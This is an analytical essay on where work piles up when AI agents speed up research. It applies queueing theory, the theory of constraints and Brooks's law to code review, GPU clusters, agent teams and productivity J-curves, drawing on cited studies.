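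OpenAI's experiment counts are similarly hard to interpret. They rose to a record in August as Codex use and compute both grew, so the rise could have come from faster coding, more chips or both. The near-levelling that Grendel1209 saw in the November charts suggests that coding no longer limited the number of experiments. Compute is an obvious candidate for the new limit, but a shortage of good ideas or of time to read results would produce the same pattern.

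*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. It also considers a compute exponent of about two thirds, which would leave about one third for people, close to the low end of Greenblatt's range. The restrictions on Astra were accidentally close to such a trial, but they moved compute from one model to another instead of taking it away.

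## Where does work pile up when code and experiments arrive faster?

An experiment that takes half an hour to code instead of four hours still has to wait for other people and machines. A colleague reviews the code, the run waits for space on the cluster, somebody scores the resulting model, and a few people decide whether the idea goes into the main training run. Each of these steps serves many researchers. If they all send more work, waiting times can grow much faster than the amount of work, even though no step has become slower.

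### Little's law and the busy reviewer

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. Its simplest result is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961 and revisited in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011):

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here λ is the number of items that arrive per day, W is the average time an item spends in the system, and L is the average number of items in the system. If a team submits 7 code changes a day and each spends a third of a day in review, about 2.3 changes are in review on average. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing.

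Working out W itself takes more assumptions. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day. Changes arrive at random times, and some take a few minutes to review while others take hours. In the standard model of such a queue, with μ for the reviewer's capacity, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The *utilisation* is λ/μ, the share of capacity in use.

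| Changes arriving per day | Utilisation | Average days in review | Average number in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

If more than 10 changes arrive a day, the queue keeps growing, so its length has no long-run average. At 12 a day, it grows by about 2 a day, and after 20 working days the reviewer is about 40 changes behind.

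Waiting times rise sharply as a reviewer nears full capacity because she can't save idle time for later. If she has nothing to review in the morning, those unused hours don't help when six changes arrive in the afternoon. A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day has room for 3 extra when 7 arrive daily, so she clears a backlog of six in about two days. When 9.5 arrive daily, she has room for only half a change extra and needs twelve days, during which another burst will probably arrive.

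Now suppose the team of researchers this reviewer serves, who used to submit 5 changes a day, all start coding eight times faster. If they keep their old mix of work, they submit 1.78 times as many changes, or 8.9 a day, and the average time in review rises from 0.2 to 0.9 days. If they instead keep spending half the day coding, they submit 40 changes a day, and the reviewer can never catch up.

Congestion can even cancel the time that faster coding saves. In an earlier example, faster coding cut a project from 20 days to 15.6. Suppose the project also needs three reviews, one after another. If the reviewer receives 7 changes a day, the reviews add one day, for a total of 21. If faster coding raises the number of changes to 9.5 a day, the reviews add six days, and the project takes 21.6. The team completes 36% more changes, but each project takes 0.6 days longer than before AI.

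By the same arithmetic, extra capacity is very valuable near the limit. When 9.5 changes arrive a day, adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time in review from two days to about an eighth of a day.

### Why uneven work waits longer

Real changes don't arrive as the standard model assumes. The British mathematician John Kingman found an approximation in 1961 that works for many other patterns:

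$$\text{average wait} \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \times \tau$$

Here ρ is utilisation and τ is the average time a review takes. The middle factor measures variability. In it, c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and c_s is the same ratio for review times. In the example above, both ratios are 1 and τ is a tenth of a day. At 95% utilisation, the wait is 19 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.9 days, and the review itself brings the total to two days. Lecture notes published by SAP (2015) state that the formula only applies while demand is below capacity. Beyond that point, waiting depends on how far capacity falls short of demand rather than on variability.

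AI can make every factor worse. More changes raise utilisation. Agents that work overnight deliver their changes in batches, which makes arrivals less regular. If seven changes arrive together each morning and each takes exactly a tenth of a day to review, they wait 0.3 days on average, whereas evenly spaced changes wouldn't wait at all. A mixture of tiny fixes and enormous rewrites makes review times more variable. If c_s doubles to 2 in the original example, the wait at 9.5 changes a day rises from 1.9 days to 4.75.

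Longer reviews add the most delay, because they increase both τ and utilisation. If each change takes 40% longer to review, a reviewer who receives 7 changes a day goes from 70% utilisation to 98%, and the average time in review rises from a third of a day to seven days. Shorter reviews have the opposite effect. At 9.5 changes a day, making reviews 10% shorter cuts the average time in review from two days to about 0.6.

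### The theory of constraints

The physicist Eliyahu Goldratt developed the *theory of constraints* in the 1980s, mainly for factories. The slowest step in a process, called the constraint, limits how much the whole process can deliver. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies this to AI coding: faster code generation doesn't raise a company's output if review and human approval remain the bottleneck.

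Each week, a hypothetical research team can write code for 8 experiments, review the code for 12, run 10 and evaluate 9. Coding is the constraint, so the team finishes 8 experiments a week. AI then doubles the team's coding capacity to 16.

| Step | Experiments it can handle per week | Growth of the queue in front of it, per week |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16 | – |
| Code review | 12 | 4 |
| Shared cluster | 10 | 2 |
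| Evaluation | 9 | 1 |

The team now finishes 9 experiments a week instead of 8, a speedup of 1.125. The other seven it codes each week become what manufacturers call inventory, half-finished work that nobody can use yet. Coding even faster would add to this inventory without increasing the number of experiments finished.

The review queue in the table grows fastest, so people will probably complain about review. But if the team hires more reviewers, experiments will wait for the cluster instead, and the team will still finish nine experiments a week.

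Goldratt's remedy has five focusing steps:

1. Identify the constraint. Here it is evaluation.
2. Exploit it, which means getting as much as possible from it as it is. The team could check runs for obvious bugs first, so that nobody evaluates a broken model.
3. Subordinate everything else to it. The team starts about nine experiments a week, even though it could code sixteen, and uses the spare hours to prepare evaluations.
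4. Elevate it by adding capacity, such as more machines or people for evaluation.
5. If the constraint has moved, start again. Once the team can evaluate more than ten experiments a week, the cluster becomes the constraint.

The third step is hard to accept because it means using a powerful new tool less. Little's law shows why it helps. If the team finishes nine experiments a week and has 18 in progress, each takes two weeks on average. With 90 in progress, the team still finishes nine a week, but each takes ten weeks on average. By then, the model the experiment was meant to improve may have changed, and the researcher will have forgotten many of the details.

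Many teams therefore set a *work-in-progress limit*, a maximum number of unfinished items. AllAboutLean, a website about manufacturing, says that reducing inventory is the main way to shorten lead time, but that inventory usually serves a purpose, mainly to buffer fluctuations. If the team allowed only one experiment at a time, its evaluators would be idle most of the week.

A limit also does little good if people write the code anyway and keep it on their own machines until there is room. The limit helps when they postpone choosing what to build, because they can then use the results of earlier experiments to decide. Open-source projects, which anyone can send code to, have begun to restrict what they accept. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) mentions limits on how many changes outsiders can have open at once, and reports that the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from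 its maintainers.

### Capacity limits and fixed delays

Researchers have to wait for a training run to finish even when there is no queue. Suppose a cluster has room for five runs at once and each takes ten days, so it finishes one every two days on average. With twice as many chips it could finish one a day, but a researcher who starts a run would still wait ten days for the result. The number of runs the cluster can hold is a capacity limit, and the ten days are a fixed delay. A lab can shorten a run by giving it more chips, but only up to a point, and those chips then aren't available for other runs.

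Decisions can be delayed both by the meeting schedule and by limited capacity. If the people who decide what enters the next model meet every two weeks, a finding waits a week on average, even when the agenda is half empty. Meeting more often would shorten that wait, but adding people to the meetings wouldn't. If the agenda is always full, the lab also has a capacity problem.

The main training run is the longest fixed delay. Suppose a lab starts one every 17 weeks. If each idea is finished a week earlier, about sixteen in seventeen still enter the same run as before and reach users no sooner. The other one enters the run before and reaches users 17 weeks sooner. The average gain is still one week per idea, but a lab could speed up its research noticeably and see no change in its next model.

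A lab can tell the two kinds of waiting apart by checking whether the wait gets shorter when the workload falls. Queues shrink, but a ten-day run still takes ten days.

### What has happened to code review

Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the company pushed more code around the organisation, which it describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. It doesn't say how long changes wait for review. The load on shared infrastructure has grown too. By its account, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion saved code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

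Ordinary software companies provide more detailed evidence. The broadest surveys, from a Google research group called DORA that studies how companies deliver software, don't show a lasting slowdown. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, AI tools delayed delivery in the 2024 survey but not in the 2025 one, though they still affected stability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the results as higher throughput, often with less stability. Drawing on interviews with engineers, Baolin and Harvey report in *Balancing AI tensions* that people frequently spend the time they save writing code on checking it.

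*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company much more closely. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

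The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. In the model above, a reviewer who was already busy more than half the time could not have kept up.

The company handled the extra pull requests by relying more on automated review and less on human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with human comments still grew by a factor of roughly 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about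 twice as many as before without comment.

Waiting times followed the same pattern. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more work bypassed careful human review. He and his colleagues conclude that reviewers had not become faster, and that the company kept up because so much work skipped them.

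Pull requests that the company attributed to AI also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so each round presumably took longer. The delay could be partly due to AI being used on harder tasks.

The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps many of the old reviews added little, or the harm to quality takes longer to appear. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the code is to maintain.

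Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the survey respondents, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Changes that were too large had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. It had also become more common for 47% to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and less common for 19%.

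The interviews suggest why a review may take longer. Reviewers used to skim code from colleagues they trusted. One said that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because nobody knows how closely the author read it. Authors were also less often able to explain their own changes. But 47% said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, while 20% said they had become more common. About 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed responded, and reviewers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

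Public code offers some counter-evidence. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that coding agents' pull requests are merged faster than people's on average, although most of the agents studied receive more comments. The comparison covers only accepted changes, and people may give agents easier tasks. Projects may also merge some agents' changes with little or no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that projects are less likely to review agents' changes than human ones, though the gap is narrowing. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes go unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that people focus their reviews on riskier code.

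The largest figures come from Faros AI, which sells analytics on developers' work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that, in the company's 2025 data, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time on review. If those percentages describe averages, Little's law implies almost four times as many pull requests in review at any moment. In a later comparison covering 22,000 developers, cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, median review time was 441.5% longer when their organisations used AI most than when they used it least. Many other things could have changed between those periods.

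Review wasn't a hard limit in any of these cases, since teams merged far more code than before. Reviewers can approve more changes by reading each one less carefully, so when review is the bottleneck, a company may see little delay but a large decline in scrutiny. For a research lab, that could mean more experiments with undetected bugs, which waste cluster time.

### Waiting for chips

A computing cluster is less flexible than a reviewer, because two jobs that each need a whole chip can't share one. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored a university cluster with 319 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models. Over ten days in autumn 2024, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several.

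Yet the cluster used only 29% of its computing capacity. This is consistent with queueing theory, because a reserved GPU is unavailable to other jobs even when it is nearly idle. Half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPU's capacity on average. Users also had to predict how long each job would run, and only about a fifth of their estimates were within a factor of two. So the cluster could have run much more research without adding chips, which is what Goldratt meant by exploiting the constraint.

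A trace from Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to the work of a frontier lab. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two clusters with 4,704 GPUs. On one of them, evaluation made up 93% of jobs but used under 1% of GPU time, while pretraining, the early stage of training, used 94%. Evaluation jobs were small and short, but they waited longest because the laboratory had reserved most GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest.

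That policy protects the most expensive runs but delays the information researchers need to decide what to do next. The evaluations also wasted GPU time. In one test of a model's coding ability, the GPU sat idle for nearly half the time while the system loaded the model, prepared data and checked its answers. The laboratory separated these steps from the part that needs a GPU and spread the work more evenly, which let it finish a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times faster.

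Even an enormous cluster can keep queues short. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed six months of data from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs and found a median scheduling delay of one second. Alibaba can fill idle GPUs with cheaper, low-priority jobs without making urgent work wait, because urgent jobs can interrupt them. Adding these low-priority jobs raised the share of GPUs in use from 68% to 93%.

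But each department at Alibaba also has a quota and can't request more than its share. A researcher whose department has used up its quota may wait weeks without appearing in the scheduler's records. The trace also leaves out the pretraining of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters. It therefore can't show whether researchers at a frontier lab wait long for chips.

A few users can also bear most of the delay, which an average wait doesn't show. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that on one cluster at the Chinese company SenseTime, three users accounted for over 70% of all queueing time, although they weren't among the ten largest users. If a whole team needs what such a user is working on, the team can be held up even when the average wait is short.

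### Waiting for decisions

There is much less evidence on whether work piles up waiting for decisions. Anthropic says its employees' work with highly capable models has produced an "explosion" of new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations, far more than the company can pursue. It gives no count and doesn't say whether people, chips or management attention ran out first.

A lab doesn't have to work through a backlog of ideas the way it does a backlog of code changes. Suppose the next main training run has room for ten new methods and researchers propose forty instead of ten. Most of the thirty left out may never deserve a place, so they aren't necessarily delayed work. If the lab can recognise the best ten, having more to choose from should improve the model even though the run still includes only ten.

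But choosing among them also takes time. If the people in charge need half a day to examine the evidence for each method, ten methods take one working week and forty take four weeks. They could reject thirty after a quick look, but this tends to favour ideas with an impressive result on a small model, and some of those fail at full scale.

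## Do more agents and more output mean more coordination?

A lab with a backlog can add workers, and AI agents make that quick and cheap. In software, though, adding workers has often failed to help. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, and added programmers when it fell behind. He later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalised this as *Brooks's law*: adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", but gave three good reasons for it.

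The first is training, because newcomers have to learn the project, usually from the people who are already behind. Suppose a lab adds five engineers to a team of five. The newcomers need four weeks to become useful, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time until then. If 20 person-weeks of work remain, the original team would finish in four weeks. With the newcomers, half the work is still left after four weeks, and all ten people need a fifth week to finish it. If 50 person-weeks remain, the larger team finishes in eight weeks instead of ten. With these numbers, adding people helps only if the original team would need more than six weeks on its own.

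Some tasks also can't be divided among workers. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved. Similarly, agents can't run a series of experiments in parallel if each experiment depends on the last.

Finally, people have to keep each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. If every pair talked for half an hour a week, each person would spend 4.5 hours a week talking in a team of 10 and 24.5 hours in a team of 50. With a 40-hour week, the team of 50 would have less total time left for other work than a team of 40.

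Later research found that Brooks's law holds only under some conditions. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1989) simulated software projects and found that adding people always made a late project more expensive, but made it later only if the newcomers took more work away from the team than they contributed. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers. Output per person fell as teams grew, and the size of the decline was related to how quickly the network of people editing the same files grew. An earlier study of open-source projects had found that output per person rose with team size. Even when output per person falls, Brooks's law may not hold, because the team as a whole may still produce more.

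### How many agents do researchers run?

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for almost 25 hours per human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. About three agents per person running during office hours would produce the August figure, as would one agent per person running day and night. OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers have four or more agents running at once, including agents started by other agents.

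Use is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, across the whole company, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day by June. If those agents ran only during an eight-hour day, each user would have to run seven or eight at once.

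The figure of 3.1 is probably already out of date, judging by Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But Emberson measures use by its list-price value rather than in hours, so some of the growth could come from more expensive models.

An agent-workday also differs from a day of human work. In eight hours, an agent might finish something that would take a person a week, or it might spend most of the time waiting for tests or pursuing a bad idea. The ratio measures agent time spent on research, regardless of how much useful work it produces.

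### Which of Brooks's problems do agents have?

Adding an agent avoids much of the training that a new team member needs. An agent starts in seconds and can read the code and documentation without taking up a month of an expert's time. But it can't take earlier failed experiments into account unless someone wrote them down or mentions them in the instructions.

Copies of the same model can also share notes exactly, which people can't. But their *context*, the text a model can take into account at once, is limited, so coding tools let a main agent start *subagents* to do parts of a job. The programmer Willison (2026) calls them a simple but effective way to handle larger tasks without using up too much of the main agent's context. The agents save context by passing on less information, and the missing detail may matter. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,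 2025) calls this drawback a "coordination tax".

Agents that edit the same code can get in each other's way. If each agent changes one of 20 files, chosen at random, two agents pick the same file 5% of the time. With four agents, the chance of at least one clash is 27%, and with eight it is 80%, because eight agents form 28 pairs. If each agent has its own copy of the code, they can all keep working, but somebody still has to combine the copies. Assigning different files to different agents prevents most clashes, if a person or a coordinating agent can divide the work that way.

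Each agent also takes up some of a person's time. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of a researcher's time, she can keep at most four agents busy, and has no time left for anything else. With a fifth, agents would have to wait for her. If each agent can work alone for 110 minutes and still needs only ten minutes of her time, the limit rises to twelve. But if the longer tasks take half an hour to check, the limit falls back to four.

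The number of links depends on who has to talk to whom. Ten researchers with three agents each form a group of forty, with 780 possible pairs. If each agent communicates only with the researcher who started it, the number of links falls to 75, with 45 between researchers and 30 between researchers and their agents. This avoids most of the growth in Brooks's formula, but every question an agent has must then go through its researcher, who may already have too many agents to supervise.

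### Why are four times the workers worth less than four times the speed?

Adding agents mostly adds parallel labour. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, considers this much less useful than making each worker faster by the same factor. One reason is that people working in parallel still have to wait for each other's results.

Researchers working in parallel also duplicate work. If ten researchers each pick one of ten equally promising ideas without consulting each other, they test only about 6.5 different ideas on average. One researcher working ten times as fast would test all ten, and could use the early results to choose what to try next.

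Growth economists call this duplication *stepping on toes*. Charles Jones included it in a 1995 model of economic growth, in which, for a given stock of existing knowledge,

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto (\text{number of researchers})^{\lambda}$$

If λ is 1, working in parallel carries no penalty. If λ is 0.5, four times as many workers make twice as much progress, and making ten times as much progress takes a hundred times as many workers. The last column of the table uses a researcher uplift of 5.3, which would double overall AI progress under Greenblatt's assumptions.

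| Exponent λ | Progress with four times the workers | Increase in workers needed to match a researcher uplift of 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | about 260-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 28-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 11-fold |
| 1 | 4 times | 5.3-fold |

With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the number of workers is equivalent to a researcher uplift of 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would then be 1.31 times as fast, compared with 1.75 times for a true uplift of 4.

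If every agent-workday were as valuable as a day of human work, OpenAI would have 4.1 workers for each one it employs, and the same exponent would give an uplift of about 2. But that assumption is doubtful, and the calculation also ignores that agents can be much faster than people. An agent that finds a fault in two hours instead of two days lets the next step start sooner, which an extra colleague working at normal speed wouldn't do.

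The right exponent for agents could be higher or lower than for people. Copies of one model may keep proposing the same ideas, which would make duplication worse. But every copy can check a shared record of what the others have tried, and people are often bad at keeping such records up to date.

Extra chips have a similar drawback because they mostly add parallel runs. Greenblatt leaves this out of his formula but doesn't expect it to make a huge difference in practice.

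### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave both the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

| Task | Score of teams compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | 80.8% higher |
| Web research, with agents that consult each other directly | 9.2% higher |
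| Planning in a game, with any team structure | 39% to 70% lower |

The financial tasks split easily into separate questions, while in the planning task each step constrained the next. Comparing twenty training settings is more like the financial tasks. If a researcher is tracing one strange result through a series of dependent tests, a team of agents may well do worse than a single agent.

Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their results before combining them. When a single agent already got more than about 45% of a task right, adding agents tended to lower the score. Teams could therefore become less useful for today's tasks as models improve, although people will probably give better models harder tasks. These patterns are only rough guides because the statistical model behind them explains about 37% of the variation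 in performance, though it picked the best structure in 87% of new cases.

The fixed budget probably makes teams look worse than they would at a lab. A team of four had to share the computation given to a single agent, whereas a lab can pay for four full agents. Kim and colleagues' headline results also concern scores, not speed. A team that scores no higher than a single agent could still be useful if it finished much sooner.

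A larger budget doesn't remove the problem, however. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) grew with the square of the number of agents, but performance still tended to rise and then fall. On logic and abstract algebra, the accuracy of the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B dropped by 27.45% when the team grew from one agent to eight. The agents repeated information and followed contradictory lines of reasoning.

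Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because agents sharing one job may each use fewer tokens simply by doing less of the work. Tokens per agent also doesn't measure how good the software was or how long it took to build.

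Wu and colleagues then tested a setup based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which specialists support one lead programmer. A coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents, combines their results and limits how much they communicate with each other. This setup produced software about as good as other multi-agent systems did, with a similar number of tokens, but it took longer. The delay is acceptable for a job that runs overnight but a problem if a researcher is waiting for the answer.

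### Could agents make teams smaller?

If agents make each researcher twice as productive, five people can do the work of ten, and the number of pairs of people falls from 45 to 10. Each person makes twice as many changes, so each pair may have twice as much to discuss, but total discussion is still less than half of what it was. If the lab instead keeps all ten people and does twice as much research, total discussion doubles.

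The saving could be larger when one person can do work that used to need several specialists. At OpenAI, over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A researcher who can prepare her own data with an agent's help doesn't need to explain the experiment to a data engineer, wait until the engineer has time and then correct any misunderstandings. The emptier office hours at OpenAI suggest that some of this is already happening.

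People may also miss some of the contact they lose. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, employees said they went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague. One regretted losing the small favours that colleagues used to do for each other. In the calculations above, fewer favours would count only as time saved. But someone who helps a colleague with a broken script also finds out what the colleague is working on, and may remember that another team tried the same thing last month.

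## How long does it take to reorganise research around new tools?

Researchers who ask an agent instead of a colleague are already changing how their lab works. Many bottlenecks depend on arrangements like this, such as who reviews which code and who may start a training run. A lab can change these arrangements, but the people who make the changes do less research in the meantime, which delays the benefit.

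### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why productivity statistics often disappoint after a major new technology arrives. A company that adopts electricity, computers or AI also has to train people, design new processes and collect data. Economists call these *intangible investments*, because they are valuable but hardly appear in a company's accounts. While people work on them, the company produces less measured output, so its productivity growth looks too low. Later the investments pay off, and growth looks too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

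Suppose ten researchers finish ten experiments a month. Agents make each of them 20% more productive straight away, so they could finish twelve. Instead, three of them spend six months writing tests, documentation and new review rules, after which the whole team can finish sixteen.

| | Before agents | During the six months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments finished per month | 10 | 8.4 | 16 |
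| Including the value of the preparations | 10 | 12 | 16 |

The team was 20% more productive from the first month, but three people were producing something other than experiments. A count of experiments alone therefore shows productivity falling by 16% and then nearly doubling. Part of the later growth also came from those three people's work.

For six months, the team still ran 3.6 fewer experiments a month than it would have by just using the agents, or 21.6 fewer in total. It then ran four more a month, so it needed about another five and a half months to catch up, almost a year after it started.

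In the 2021 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected US productivity figures for the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software. With that correction, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official statistics.

### Why factories gained little from electric motors at first

The best-known case of such a delay is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the spread of computers. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electrification. A steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines could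 stop.

The first factories to electrify kept nearly all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Some later factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Owners could put machines wherever the work required only once every machine had its own motor. They usually put them on a single floor, so that materials moved in one direction from start to finish.

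Amdahl's law helps explain why the first step achieved so little. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even free power would have lowered costs by at most 3%. But moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, and a better layout could reduce that.

Electric motors provided about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929, some 45 years after their first use in a factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow start largely to old factories that still worked well enough. Replacing them wasn't profitable until the 1920s, when electricity had become cheaper and companies were investing in new plants. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and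 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades.

David and Wright warn against attributing the gains to electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, regardless of how they powered their machines.

Damron tested the story using reports from 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. After allowing for lasting differences between mills, he found that electrification raised output per worker by 10%, and output relative to labour, machines and power by 9%. Even free power could not by itself have produced these gains. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than those that combined it with steam or water, though better-run mills may have been quicker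 to convert completely.

Some delays had causes other than factory layout. In other industries, factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Corporations, which usually had more capital, also electrified their factories more often than individual owners did.

### What happens when companies adopt AI

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Both years were before ChatGPT, and the AI consisted of things like cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail.

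They combined the answers about AI use in 2021 into an index. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar plants. When they followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, the same difference in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of around 2%.

A third method gave an estimated loss of about 44%. It compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers didn't, on the assumption that this expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample. McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical, and it would be a mistake to expect losses that large at a software company, let alone an AI lab.

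Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster through 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. This fits a J-curve, but the data leave out firms that went out of business in between, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The surveys also can't show when the gains began to outweigh the losses.

McElheran and colleagues think much of the loss was real, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a measurement error. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, as a lab accumulates unfinished work when experiments wait for review. The losses were largest at plants at least 25 years old. Many of these plants gave up practices that had served them well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers. Giving up such practices could explain about half of the older plants' loss.

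The company that He and colleagues followed for 28 months took time to get the full gain from AI, but its output didn't obviously dip first. Its developers opened about 12% more pull requests once they began to use AI, and the gain grew with use to 50%. He and colleagues compared developers within the same calendar month, so a general trend at the company can't explain the gain, although developers chose for themselves how much to use the tools. Announcing the target made little difference on its own.

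The gains were larger in code repositories created since 2022, and the oldest code hardly benefited. This resembles the difference between new and old factories. But new code may just be easier for AI to work with, in which case adjustment would not close the gap.

### What an AI lab has to rebuild

A lab that gives its researchers agents and changes nothing else is in the position of the Taftville mill. At least five things have to change before it gets the full benefit:

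- *Review rules.* Somebody has to decide which changes need a careful human reader, which need only automated checks, and who is responsible if those checks miss something.
- *Test suites.* Experienced engineers know which parts of the training code break easily. An agent may learn this only when a test fails, so engineers have to turn what they know into tests.
- *Documentation for agents.* A colleague might mention over lunch that one dataset contains duplicates. An agent needs to find this in writing.
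- *Access to clusters.* Limits that suit a person who starts two runs a day don't suit agents that could start two hundred overnight. The lab needs budgets, priorities and permissions for them.
- *How projects are chosen.* When a prototype took two weeks, it made sense to argue about proposals first. If it takes an afternoon, the lab can ask for a first result before the meeting.

Documentation may limit how much complexity AI agents add to code. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, sorted about 500 open-source projects by whether the developers had saved instructions for AI tools alongside the code. After adopting agents, both groups saved 28 to 38% more changes. But where agents were a project's first AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% without instructions and by 27% with them. Disciplined teams may write both better instructions and simpler code,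 so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the benefit of instructions as a hypothesis.

Writing instructions takes much less work than building a factory, but companies often don't do it. In a separate sample of 441 company repositories, two thirds had no instruction files. Teams never updated 74% of the files they did write.

### How long might a lab need?

Several things should make the lag short at a leading lab. Its researchers understand the tools unusually well. Anthropic and OpenAI also make their own coding agents, so they can adapt the agents as well as the work. Most of the leading labs are young companies, and younger firms lost less in McElheran and colleagues' data. And unlike electric motors in factories, agents can do part of the reorganising themselves, by helping to write tests and documentation.

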